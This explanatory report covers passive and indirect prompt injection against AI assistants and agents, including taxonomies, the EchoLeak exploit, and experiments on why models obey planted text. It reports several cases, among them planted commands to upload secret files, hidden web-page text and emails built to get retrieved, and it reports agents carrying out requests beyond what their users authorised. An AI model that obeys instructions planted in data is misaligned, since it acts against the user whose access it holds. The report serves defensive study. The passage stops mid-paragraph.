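# Passive prompt injection: attacks that wait for an AI system to read poisoned data

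## How AI assistants come to read text written by strangers

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend it to follow. In a passive prompt injection, the attacker puts those instructions into data such as an email, a web page or a shared file, and they take effect when an AI system reads the data while doing its work. Security researchers do not all agree on which attacks count as passive. The attacker never converses with the system, and the person using it usually never sees the text. The attack is possible because much of what current assistants read while carrying out a request comes from people who had no part in making the request.

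### What the model works from

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, piece by piece. Training gives it general knowledge and habits, but for the details of a particular task it has only the text it is given, which engineers call the context. A user who types a question into a chat window supplies a small part of the context, and the application around the model supplies the rest.

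The developer's instructions usually come first in the model's context. They set out what the product is for, how the model should behave and what it may do, and the user does not normally see them. The user's request follows, along with the earlier turns of the conversation. If the application can search, it adds passages from the documents it finds. If the model can operate other software, the application adds that software's output. Many assistants also keep notes between sessions, such as a user's job title or dislike of long replies, and the application copies these into the context when a new session begins.

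An AI assistant's instructions and the text it is given to read reach the model as a single sequence. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, was somewhat surprised by how crudely developers joined the two. Those who built products on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, wrote a fixed sentence, such as a request to translate into Spanish, added the customer's text to the end and sent the whole string to the model. Current systems label the parts by origin, but the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they label, and a model can still act on words that it should only have read.

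### From answering to acting

The first public version of ChatGPT worked from its training and what the user typed. Within a few months of its release, companies had announced products that combined a language model with retrieval, tools, or both. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) lists Microsoft's Bing Chat, Google's Bard, Microsoft's "Copilot" assistants for office work and for security teams, and many plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services.

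In retrieval, an application turns the user's request into a search of outside documents, ranks the results and copies the best matches into the model's context. Bing Chat did this with web pages. It also had a sidebar in Microsoft's browser that let the model read the open page if the user switched it on. Other applications retrieved text from a person's own files or a company's documentation.

To let a model take actions, the developer lists functions, called tools, in the context, with a description of what each one does and what information it needs. When the model's output contains a call to one of them in the agreed format, ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then produces its next output from the enlarged context, and that output may be another call. Greshake and colleagues pointed to two methods that showed how to get this behaviour. Toolformer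 trained a model to decide which function to call, when, and with which arguments. ReAct had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, using the result of each action in the next step. A language model that can call tools and act on the results is called an agent.

The agent loop matters for security because text the agent retrieves in one step, such as a web page or an email, helps determine its next action. Whoever wrote that text therefore has some influence, usually harmless, over what the agent does.

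### One request, step by step

Suppose Dana, who organises training courses for a firm, has an AI assistant with three tools: one searches her mail, one searches her files, and one sends mail in her name. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues named personal assistants with similar abilities as a likely target. Dana asks the assistant to find the venue's latest quote for the June course, check it against the budget, and tell her colleague Priya whether they can afford it.

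At this point the context holds the developer's instructions, a note that the assistant saved some weeks ago, and Dana's request. The model's first output is a call to the mail search, with the venue's name and the word "quote". The search returns three messages: the quote, a thread that a colleague forwarded to Dana, and a newsletter from a furniture-hire firm that mentions the venue. The model then calls the file search and gets back the course budget and a brochure that Dana saved from one of the venue's earlier emails. The context now holds the two figures the task requires, a quote of £4,200 and a budget of £4,500. The model's third call sends Priya a two-line email saying that the quote is within budget. The mail software confirms that the email was sent, and Dana sees a short message saying that the job is done.

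| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Could a stranger have written any of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions and list of tools | The company that makes the assistant | No |
| Saved note about Dana's courses | The assistant, in an earlier session | Yes, if the note drew on an email or a file |
| Dana's request | Dana | Only if she pasted in text from elsewhere |
| Email with the quote | The venue's sales office | Yes |
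| Forwarded thread | A colleague and, further down, a caterer | Yes, the caterer's part |
| Newsletter | The furniture-hire firm | Yes |
| Course budget | The finance team and an outside bookkeeper who can edit the file | Yes, the bookkeeper's entries |
| Saved brochure | The venue | Yes |
| Confirmation of sending | The mail software | No |

Nothing went wrong here, and the assistant did what Dana wanted. But to answer a question about one email and one spreadsheet, it read text from four outside parties, and Dana looked at none of that text while the assistant worked. The newsletter contributed nothing to the answer, but its text was still in the context when the model wrote the message to Priya, and the model could have sent mail to any address then.

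Some of these entries are less obvious sources of strangers' text. The forwarded thread came from a colleague's address, so a check on the sender would not have flagged the caterer's words further down. The saved note looks like the assistant's own work, but Greshake and colleagues observed that a memory add-on for ChatGPT's plugins stored retrieved documents along with the current conversation. Even a request typed by a user like Dana can contain a stranger's text. The same paper cites an exploit in which a web page added instructions to text that a visitor copied from it and then pasted into ChatGPT.

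Untrusted content here means any text in the assistant's context that someone other than the developer or the user could have written. This includes the colleague's covering note and the finance team's figures, because the assistant cannot reliably tell what a colleague wrote from what a colleague passed on.

### Direct and indirect injection

The two main forms of prompt injection differ in who supplies the text. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. In indirect injection, the instructions are in third-party content that the model processes for someone else, such as the newsletter in Dana's mailbox.

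The two forms also tend to hurt different people. In a direct attack, a user acts against the developer, typically by trying to make the product reveal its confidential instructions or produce something the developer has prohibited. Dana would gain little by attacking her own assistant this way, since it can reach only the mail and files she can already open. An outsider who gets an instruction into her mailbox would gain much more, because the assistant would carry it out with Dana's access and in her name.

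The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used guidance on software risks, makes the same distinction. OWASP's *LLM01* describes indirect injection as occurring when a model accepts input from external sources that an attacker can control. It also, somewhat loosely, treats direct injection and "jailbreaking" as the same thing. A jailbreak gets a model past the limits its maker has set on what it will produce. An injection exploits the mixing of a developer's instructions with other people's text, and it need not break any such limit. Dana's assistant, for example, is allowed to send email. A later edition, OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, adds that the injected text can work even when people cannot see it, as long as the model parses it.

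Direct prompt injection came to light first. In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, privately reported the weakness to OpenAI under the name "command injection". That same month, a Twitter user publicly asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to a "prompt-injection attack". Public demonstrations made the problem widely known in September. On the 11th, Riley Goodside posted several examples in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a passage from English to French, and the passage contained an instruction to drop the translation and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to his request that the passage might contain such tricks and that the model must not follow them.

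Willison wrote about the examples the next day and proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a user name, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped that language models might one day offer something similar, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

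A practical case followed within days, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot on September 15 that used GPT-3 to reply to any post mentioning remote work. Willison recorded that people soon got it to recite its instructions and make a threat against the president. The bot resembled later assistants in that it took input from strangers, in this case anyone on Twitter. But its replies to hostile posts went to the people who had written them, and the only damage was embarrassment for the startup.

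The indirect form entered the research literature in February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues at Saarland University, the CISPA research centre and the company sequire technology published the first version of their paper. They argued that everyone had until then assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They showed that an attacker with no access to the system could affect other people's sessions by placing instructions where a model was likely to retrieve them. In Bing Chat's sidebar, for example, invisible text on a web page could steer the model. A revised version of the paper covers Bing Chat after its move to GPT-4, code-completion tools and some applications that the group built on GPT-4 to test the attacks. Because the researchers constructed the attacks themselves and described them case by case, their work shows that indirect injection was possible against products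 in public use, but not how often it would succeed or whether real attackers were trying it.

### First on OWASP's list

OWASP also ranks the ten most serious security risks to applications that use language models. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on August 3 and says hundreds of experts developed it, with research on thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection ranks first for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also lists it first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

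OWASP ranked prompt injection first, but by the raw number of incidents it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which cites the OWASP document. OWASP argues that companies work hard to keep such attacks out, so few clean examples reach a public database and "the public count understates the risk". That may well be right, since an attack is presumably easy to miss when the victim never sees the text. But the count would also be low if few attackers had tried it so far, and nothing in the list shows which explanation is correct. The first-place ranking is best read as a measure of how much the people who defend these systems worry about the problem.

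The evidence is firmer for excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. It rose from sixth place to third. In the September 2 announcement (OWASP, 2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly (Zenity supports the project, and Bargury has an interest in the subject). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, linked the new edition to the shift from models that generate content to agents that act, and said that people securing such systems must assume they will sometimes "fail or be fooled". In Dana's case, the two risks combine through the tool that sends mail. A hostile line in the newsletter would be a nuisance if her assistant could only summarise, but an assistant that can write to any address could send her files to a stranger.

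The list has no separate entry for indirect injection. Its first entry covers both users who type an attack into a chatbot and outsiders who leave one in a document.

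## What "passive" and "active" mean in prompt injection

Some writers would call a hostile email to Dana a passive attack, because nothing happens until her assistant reads it. Others would give it as the standard example of an active attack, because the attacker picked Dana and sent her the message. Researchers publish success rates under both labels, so a reader who assumes the wrong meaning can misinterpret the numbers.

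### Where the terms come from

Greshake and colleagues listed four ways of getting an indirect injection to a model, and later papers usually start from their list. They call a method passive if it relies on retrieval, meaning that the attacker puts text where an application may look for information and waits for the application to fetch it. The text might be on a website or in a social media post that a search could return, and the attacker can use search engine optimisation to push the page up the results. For a code-completion model, the text might be in a public code repository. It can also be in a private collection of files, if the attacker finds a way to add to it.

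In active injections, the attacker sends malicious text to the model, for example in an email that a spam filter, personal assistant or AI-equipped mail program will process. In user-driven injections, the attacker tricks a person into entering the text, for instance by promising a surprising answer to a prompt whose instructions are in another language.

Hidden injections, the last category on the list, are defined by how the text escapes notice rather than how it reaches the model. An attacker may use a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one, or may put the words inside an image. Attackers can hide text this way with any delivery method, since an image can sit on a web page or arrive by email.

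An attack can also be both active and passive. The furniture-hire firm's newsletter reached Dana by email, which makes it active in Greshake's sense. But her assistant read it only because it matched a search for the venue's name, and relying on retrieval is characteristic of a passive method. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) describes a real exploit that combined the two in the same way. The exploit, EchoLeak, worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot and was disclosed by the security firm Aim Labs in June 2025. The attacker sent a long email that repeated its instructions under many topic headings, so that Copilot would be more likely to retrieve it whatever the user asked about.

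### How later writers changed the meanings

*An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) reviews papers, forums and websites up to September 2023 and sorts the attacks into six direct and four indirect classes. It keeps Greshake's active, passive and user-driven labels, and treats "hidden" as another name for user-driven. But it extends "passive" to include text on web pages that developers may later scrape to train a model. It also adds a separate class, virtual prompt injection, for another kind of poisoned training data, in which the attacker tampers with the examples that teach a model to follow instructions.

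Rossi and colleagues chose not to test any of their four indirect classes, which are based only on other people's reports. To test a passive injection, they would have had to leave harmful text on a web page for a long time, and a user-driven one would have required people who did not know they were taking part.

A broader usage covers both emails and web pages. The undated glossary of NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the accounts and credentials that software uses, defines passive prompt injection as malicious instructions in content that an AI system will later process automatically. Its examples include inbound emails, support tickets, contracts and web pages, all of which an attacker can use without access to the chat. This usage has much less support in the research literature than Greshake's, but it is closer to the ordinary meaning of "passive" and groups together attacks that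 exploit the same weakness.

The meaning of "active" has also shifted. The survey *Attack and defense techniques in large language models (2025)* uses "active injection" for techniques that strengthen a direct attack, such as splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. An injection sent by email would not count as active under that definition.

This report uses "passive" in the broad sense, so an email and a web page can both carry a passive injection, as long as the attacker does not converse with the system. Where the narrower, retrieval-only meaning matters, the report identifies it as Greshake's.

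### An experiment that compared the two

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, put numbers on "passive" and "active", though with meanings of their own. The three Purdue University researchers studied models that turn industrial paperwork into standard records. They used six tasks:

- converting a datasheet into a standard product description
- summarising the hazards in a supplier's safety data sheet
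- writing maintenance orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes
- extracting suppliers' quotes
- producing quality-control reports
- classifying goods from shipping manifests.

In the passive condition, the researchers hid a malicious instruction at a random place in the source document. In the active condition, they added it to the end of the prompt. The instructions had five aims: to override part of the task, leave out information, falsify it, break the required format, or leak something confidential. The researchers wrote each instruction to leave a telltale string in the output if it worked, then used a program to search for those strings.

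Across 3,000 injection trials on five models, the attack succeeded 65.1% of the time. The rate was 57.0% for passive text and 73.2% for active text. Active text succeeded more often for every aim. For example, its success rate was 58% for override instructions, compared with 37% for passive text, and 72% for leaks, compared with 58%.

Success depended far more on the model than on the condition. It ranged from 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other two open-weight models, from Meta and Mistral AI, were also above 80%, and GPT-4o was at 55.8%. All three open-weight models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The averages of 57.0% and 73.2% count each model equally, so they mostly reflect models that a company would have little reason to choose now.

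The paper also lists "Claude 4.6 Sonnet" among its models but reports results for "Claude Sonnet 5", so it is unclear which model produced the lowest rate. The described design (two conditions, five aims, three variants of each, five models, six tasks and five documents per task) multiplies to 4,500 trials. Two variants of each instruction would give exactly 3,000, which may be what the researchers ran. The scoring can also mistake a warning for a failure. In one output, Claude flagged a suspicious confidential section in a supplier's document but quoted its reference number in the warning. This leaked the number, although Claude had not obeyed the instruction in any ordinary sense.

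Watson and colleagues cite Greshake's categories but test a different distinction. An instruction in a hostile email reaches the model inside a document, which is Watson's passive condition. Their active condition represents an attacker who can add words to the prompt itself, perhaps by tampering with the software that assembles it, and few outsiders can do that. The experiment therefore could not show that emails are more dangerous than web pages, even if it were carried out perfectly.

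It is also unclear why the appended text did better. Watson and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to what they read last, but the appended text differed from the hidden text in its apparent source as well as its position. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises vendors' published rules on whose instructions a model should follow, which give medium authority to a user's message and none to retrieved documents or uploaded files. A model trained on such rules might favour instructions in the prompt wherever they appeared. A third condition, with the instruction at the end of a document that was placed last, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

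### Five questions in place of one word

The terms "passive" and "active" combine several distinctions, and considering each one separately clears up much of the confusion. The table separates them for four attacks.

| Question | Email to Dana | Text on a public web page | Text Dana copies from a page and pastes | Message typed into a company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who puts the text into the context? | Her assistant | Any assistant that opens the page | Dana | The attacker |
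| Sent or planted? | Sent | Planted | Planted | Neither, as the attacker is in the conversation |
| Does the attacker choose the victim? | Yes | Not usually | Not usually | Yes, the company |
| What triggers the reading? | The email's arrival, or a later search | A search, or a visit to the page | Dana's request | The attacker's message |
| What feedback does the attacker get? | None, unless the assistant replies or contacts an outside address | None, unless the assistant contacts an outside address | None, unless the assistant contacts an outside address | Every reply |

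Whose access the attacker gains depends largely on who puts the text into the context. An attacker who types into a company's chatbot normally gets the same access as any customer, and the company can block the account. An instruction that Dana's assistant fetches runs with Dana's permissions, but the software has a record that the text came from a mailbox or a website and can mark it as untrusted. If Dana pastes the instruction in herself, the software loses that record because the text arrives as part of her message.

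An attacker can address the text to a chosen target, as in an email or a calendar invitation (sent delivery), or leave it where a system may later find it (planted delivery). *Conartist (2026)*, a study that attacks computer-using agents to find their weaknesses, includes both. In its mailbox scenario, the attacker sends an email. In the others, the attacker submits a record through an ordinary database form, publishes a web page, posts a review of a hotel or restaurant, or changes a file in a shared folder. Sending takes little more than an address, while planting requires permission to write somewhere the victim's assistant will look and a good guess about where that is.

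An attacker who plants instructions must predict where the assistant will go, and investigators can face the same problem. *Who Owns This Agent? (2026)* proposes tracing a rogue agent to its owner by getting it to read identifiable markers. An investigator who cannot contact the agent directly must predict which people and sites it will visit next, because it will not read a marker placed elsewhere. Sent text usually passes through a mail server or calendar service, where a filter can inspect it before the assistant does, but planted text may sit on a site that the defender does not control. One copy of planted text can also affect every assistant that reads it.

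Whether an attacker targets a particular victim is a separate question from whether they send the text or leave it to be found. A spammer can email a million strangers, and an employee with a grudge can plant text in a folder that only one department uses. An attacker who has picked a victim can write about that person's actual work and tools. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, Schneier presents research that demonstrated 14 scenarios for targeted attacks of this kind against assistants built on Google's Gemini, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. An attacker with no particular victim in mind has to write for unknown users and models. Wide distribution also gives defenders more copies to find, whereas a single email to one person may leave no trace outside that person's mailbox.

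What triggers an injection affects whether anyone is watching when it happens. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, lists "triggered" injection alongside direct and indirect. MITRE's entry *Triggered* describes an injection set off by a user action or an event in the victim's environment, where the malicious text may have been there already. If Dana's question sets it off, she is waiting for an answer and might notice a strange one, but if her assistant processes each new email as it arrives, she may be asleep. A defender can limit what the assistant does in the background, when no one is there to approve an action.

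Attackers use feedback to improve their attacks. A person typing into a chatbot can reword a failed attack within seconds, though each failure adds to the operator's logs. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell (2026)*, a study of attacks on personal agents, assumes that the attacker has one attempt and never sees the victim's agent react. The attacker does not know which model runs the agent, what the user has asked it to do, or whether it will read the text in the foreground or the background. But they can build a similar agent and revise the text until it works on that one, so the limit of one attempt on the real system does not protect defenders much.

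### Hard cases

Suppose Dana copies a paragraph from the venue's website and asks her assistant to shorten it, and the paragraph contains an instruction she cannot see. Damianakis and Psounis's formal definition would classify this as a direct injection, because the attacker's text is in the user's message. But they also describe the attacker in a direct injection as the user, and Dana is not the attacker. In their summary of vendors' rules, text quoted inside a user's message has no authority. McHugh argues that the type of delivery depends on how the content crossed a trust boundary, and that its presence in a chat message is not enough to determine it. That seems right. Dana gave the assistant the paragraph as material to work on, so this is a passive injection.

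If she had instead copied a "clever prompt" from a forum and submitted it as her request, she would have given the instruction herself, without understanding it. Greshake's user-driven category includes both cases, but only pasted material fits the definition used here.

A link that pre-fills a prompt belongs in the same category as the clever prompt. Some chat products can open with text from a link already in the message box. If Dana clicks such a link and sends the message, the model receives what appears to be her request, which a well-behaved assistant should follow. The product has no outside document to mark as untrusted, so the useful protection is to show Dana the text and wait for her to press send.

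Poisoned training data differs from passive prompt injection in when the model reads the text. Rossi and colleagues would count a hostile web page as passive even if a model read it only during training. By the time such a model misbehaves, the page is no longer in its context. The effect is in the model's learned parameters, so a filter on Dana's incoming mail would find nothing, and deleting the page would not help. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as separate classes of attack. Its glossary entry for *prompt injection* describes an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. Poisoning training data doesn't require this, and this report's definition also excludes it.

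Instructions that site owners put on their own pages are harder to classify, because owners have every right to write there. An owner might add a line telling AI scrapers to mention the site's name or not to summarise it. In a similar example from OWASP, an employer puts an instruction in a job advert to expose applications written with AI, and an applicant who doesn't know about it uses a model to improve a résumé. OWASP classifies this as unintentional injection, which fits the applicant's part in it, but the employer planted the instruction deliberately.

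If the applicant's model follows the employer's instruction against the applicant's wishes, the employer has carried out a passive injection, even if its motives were good. But if an assistant respects certain notices from site owners because its developer decided it should, that is not an injection.

Finally, an AI system can follow an instruction that nobody meant for it. A colleague's old email might end with a request to forward it to the whole team, and an assistant asked only to summarise the thread might do so. Greshake and colleagues noted that retrieved text had already accidentally provoked unwanted behaviour, such as hostility. OWASP counts unintentional cases as injections, while NIST's definition requires an attack. This report's definition also requires someone to have placed the instruction for an AI system to follow, so it excludes the colleague's email. The assistant has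 still made the same mistake that an attacker would exploit, and a defence that only detects malicious intent would miss it.

Harmless text also makes attacks harder to count. When Google searched web pages for common injection phrases, most matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, security articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

### Whether "direct" and "indirect" are enough

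The term "passive" may be unnecessary. McHugh's component model breaks a prompt injection into seven parts so that analysts can compare attacks that use different words, and it allows only two values for delivery, direct and indirect. It has separate fields for the channel, such as email or web, and for persistence, which is whether the text stays in the system after the first reading.

Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, PIAtlas, groups attacks into six classes by how the text gets a model to comply. Delivery is not part of the taxonomy, and their collection of 444,498 attack instructions records it only as background data. They point out that an attacker can move the same words from an email to a web page without changing how those words work on the model. They also find that the main standards and industry lists share little beyond the direct/indirect split, which is an argument for keeping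 that distinction, since it is already widely used.

This is probably the better approach for studying why models obey, but it leaves out too much for someone defending a product. Damianakis and Psounis themselves report that most publicly disclosed incidents combine a plain instruction with a delivery trick.

The split can also hide whether an attacker sees the system's replies. Rossi and colleagues describe a customer-service mailbox where a model reads and answers messages. In McHugh's scheme, a hostile email to that mailbox is most naturally indirect, as is one to Dana. But the customer-service system writes back, so the attacker can study each answer and send a better attempt. After the first exchange, the attack is no longer passive because the attacker is conversing with the system.

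Researchers also don't all use "direct" and "indirect" in the same way. *Who Owns This Agent?* uses "direct" when an attacker can reach the agent on demand, for instance by chat or phone, and "indirect" when the attacker has to leave text where the agent may find it. This is close to the difference between sending and planting. McHugh's scheme could include most of the five questions as additional fields. It already records how results get back to the attacker, which covers much of the feedback question, but it has no field for what triggered the reading or whether the attacker chose the victim.

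## Why a model obeys text it was only asked to read

Dana's assistant reads her request and the furniture-hire firm's newsletter as parts of the same text. A person would easily see that only the request came from Dana, but a language model has to infer this, partly from cues that the newsletter's author controls.

### One sequence of tokens

Software splits the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding in Dana's request as in the newsletter. Each layer of the model then updates every token's numbers using those of the tokens before it, applying the same calculation to all the text, whoever wrote it. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token.

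The markers that label each part of the context, for example as the user's message or a tool's result, are tokens too. A well-built application stops outsiders from inserting genuine markers, but even genuine markers have no fixed effect on the model's output. The model learns how to respond to them during training, as it does with any other token. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

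Obedience also comes from training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that a model that has only learned to continue text may respond to one arithmetic question with another. Users once got answers by laying out their prompts as a dialogue. Developers later turned that layout into formal markers, then trained models to follow text marked as the user's and to treat tool results as information.

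In ordinary conversations, however, text with the user's marker also sounds like a user, because it contains questions and requests. A model can fit such examples by learning to obey the marker, by learning to obey anything phrased as a request, or by some mixture of the two. A request inside Dana's newsletter has the tool's marker but the user's phrasing, so whether the model obeys it may depend on which of these it learned.

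### How models tell who is speaking

Ye and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as its input. They trained it on identical passages of web text wrapped in the markers for five roles, so that it could learn only from the markers. They then applied it to 200 real conversations on each of four models. When they put users' messages under the tool marker, the probe still gave the messages an average probability of 76–88% of being user text. The probability of tool output never rose above 20%, so the marker had some effect, but far less than the way the text was written.

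The group also tested whether this confusion predicts behaviour. They put a command to upload a secret file into random web pages, using 212 different framings around it, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the probe's measure of similarity to user text, and 70% of the time when it scored highest. The command stayed the same, so its wording cannot explain the difference. But the researchers varied the surrounding text and did not alter the model's internal state directly, so the framings may have influenced the agent in ways the probe does not measure. They also probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

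More training does not necessarily teach a model to use role markers. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data meant to make it put the developer's instructions above the user's. They gave it a developer's message that restricted what it could answer, then added a sentence telling it to ignore the restrictions. A model that distinguished the roles would refuse if the user had written that sentence and comply if the developer had. The tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the developer. The original model refused 100% and 74% of the time, so the tuning had made it less sensitive to who was speaking, apparently by teaching it to reject the sentence wherever it appeared.

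Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text was material to work on. The model resisted attacks better, but its output hardly changed when they swapped the developer's and user's texts, which suggested that it was responding to familiar kinds of task. Training on more varied examples corrected this, but the team found that the model now treated whatever came first as the instructions. On one type of attack, a few general sentences placed before the real task cut its accuracy from 100% to below 50%. The researchers could patch this shortcut too, but they expected others to appear.

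These were small or older models, and current ones ignore most plain planted commands. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, all but one model followed a standard command in a web page at most 2% of the time. They attribute such results to models memorising what attacks look like, which would explain why people who keep rewording an attack still succeed. But we can't tell from a low failure rate alone whether a model has memorised attacks or understood roles.

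### Why the SQL comparison misleads

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a database attack that parameterised queries reliably prevent. In a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command with a gap where the visitor's name will go, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the gap. If a visitor types a fragment of a command, the database searches for that text as a name. This holds for every input, so the programmer does not have to anticipate what attackers will type.

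David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A database executes instructions and stores data, he argued, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour instructions or highlight which text is data, but he said these methods impose a distinction that the model itself does not have. He thought there was a good chance that nobody would ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

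David C preferred to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Dana's assistant fits the description because it can send mail in her name, which a stranger cannot do. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he called language models "inherently confusable". He advised limiting what the surrounding system can do and, if the remaining risk is intolerable, considering not using a language model at all.

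A parameterised query guarantees that a database treats input as data, but nobody can guarantee that a model will do the same for every input. This is a better reason to reject the comparison with SQL injection than the argument that models only predict next tokens. A system that only predicts tokens can still learn to treat labelled text differently, and the experiments on roles show that models do this to some extent.

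Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) object to the comparison with SQL injection for a different reason in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. SQL injection usually affects a database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to use. They think the comparison makes people underestimate the damage and assume that a sufficiently accurate classifier would solve the problem.

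### The case that no fixed rule can work

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, go further than the NCSC. Their paper, from May 2026, argues that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate work. The argument depends on three claims:

1. A model judges what to follow from the content and context it is given.
2. Useful tasks sometimes require it to follow instructions found in data, as when Dana tells her assistant to do what a support ticket asks.
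3. An attacker can write a context in which a harmful request looks appropriate.

### Whether developers can mark text as data

An application knows where each piece of text came from and could build that information into the model's input. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) did this in *ASIDE* by changing the embeddings. Their method splits the numbers in each data token's embedding into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees, so "send" has a different embedding in a newsletter than in a request. The application applies the rotation, and nothing written in the newsletter can undo it. The researchers then fine-tuned models on ordinary examples that contained no attacks.

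The test used to measure the effect comes from *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). It inserts a small unrelated task into either the instructions or the data and checks whether the model carries it out only when it appears in the instructions. Depending on the model, rotation raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the same model with ordinary markers. Attack success also fell, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks and from 45% to 36% on a harder set. The models still obeyed some planted commands despite having a reliable signal on every token, because the signal influences the model's calculation but doesn't rule out any particular result. The method also assumes that the developer can decide in advance what counts as data, such as all email.

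Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, claim to prove that no defence inside a standard model can be perfect. Part of the proof concerns guessing whether one of the model's internal representations came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap, so any overlap means some errors are unavoidable.

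The overlap is certain for single words, since "send" occurs in both kinds of text. But a model does not judge words one at a time. The representations in its later layers depend on the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap without proving it. Their definition of security requires a model to make the same decision about two inputs that mean the same thing, however they are encoded. This does not suit planted instructions well, because a model that obeyed every planted command in every encoding would meet the definition.

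The theorem does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, block untrusted text from influencing decisions, or leave decisions about tools to an outside program. So the claim that a model judges from content and context is true of the assistants people use now, but not necessarily of every system that could contain a language model.

### When an assistant should follow what it reads

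Even if text were marked perfectly, the assistant would still have to decide what to do with it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The approval is a factual claim, and the right response depends on whether it is true. An assistant that let nothing in an email affect its actions would ignore genuine approvals along with false ones.

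Many tasks avoid this difficulty because an assistant can summarise a contract or extract a price without doing anything the document asks. When Dana says "do what this ticket asks", the authority comes from her, so a developer could try the rule that data has no authority unless the user grants it. The assistant would then have to judge how much authority she granted. If the ticket asks for a change to a booking and for the list of attendees, her instruction literally covers both.

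Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian approach this through contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a transfer of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions for sharing it. For example, Dana can properly send the course budget to Priya but not to the caterer. The researchers apply the same test to an agent's actions, with the user's permission as one of the conditions.

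Researchers tested how well models judge the limits of a permission, using 300 scenarios in which a user delegated certain actions to an agent and a later message asked for something else. With no record of earlier requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After the models saw examples of legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The agents still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests.

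In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained a request that the agent's user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. Neither experiment involved an attacker. The results support the claim that some work requires acting on requests found in data, and show that a clearly stated limit can prevent many of the mistakes.

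### Attacks that look like ordinary business

To test attacks that contain no typical injection wording, such as a command to ignore instructions, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the reader's assistant already had permission to act, perhaps under a company policy. In the other, it merely said, for instance, that an automated reply would be fine.

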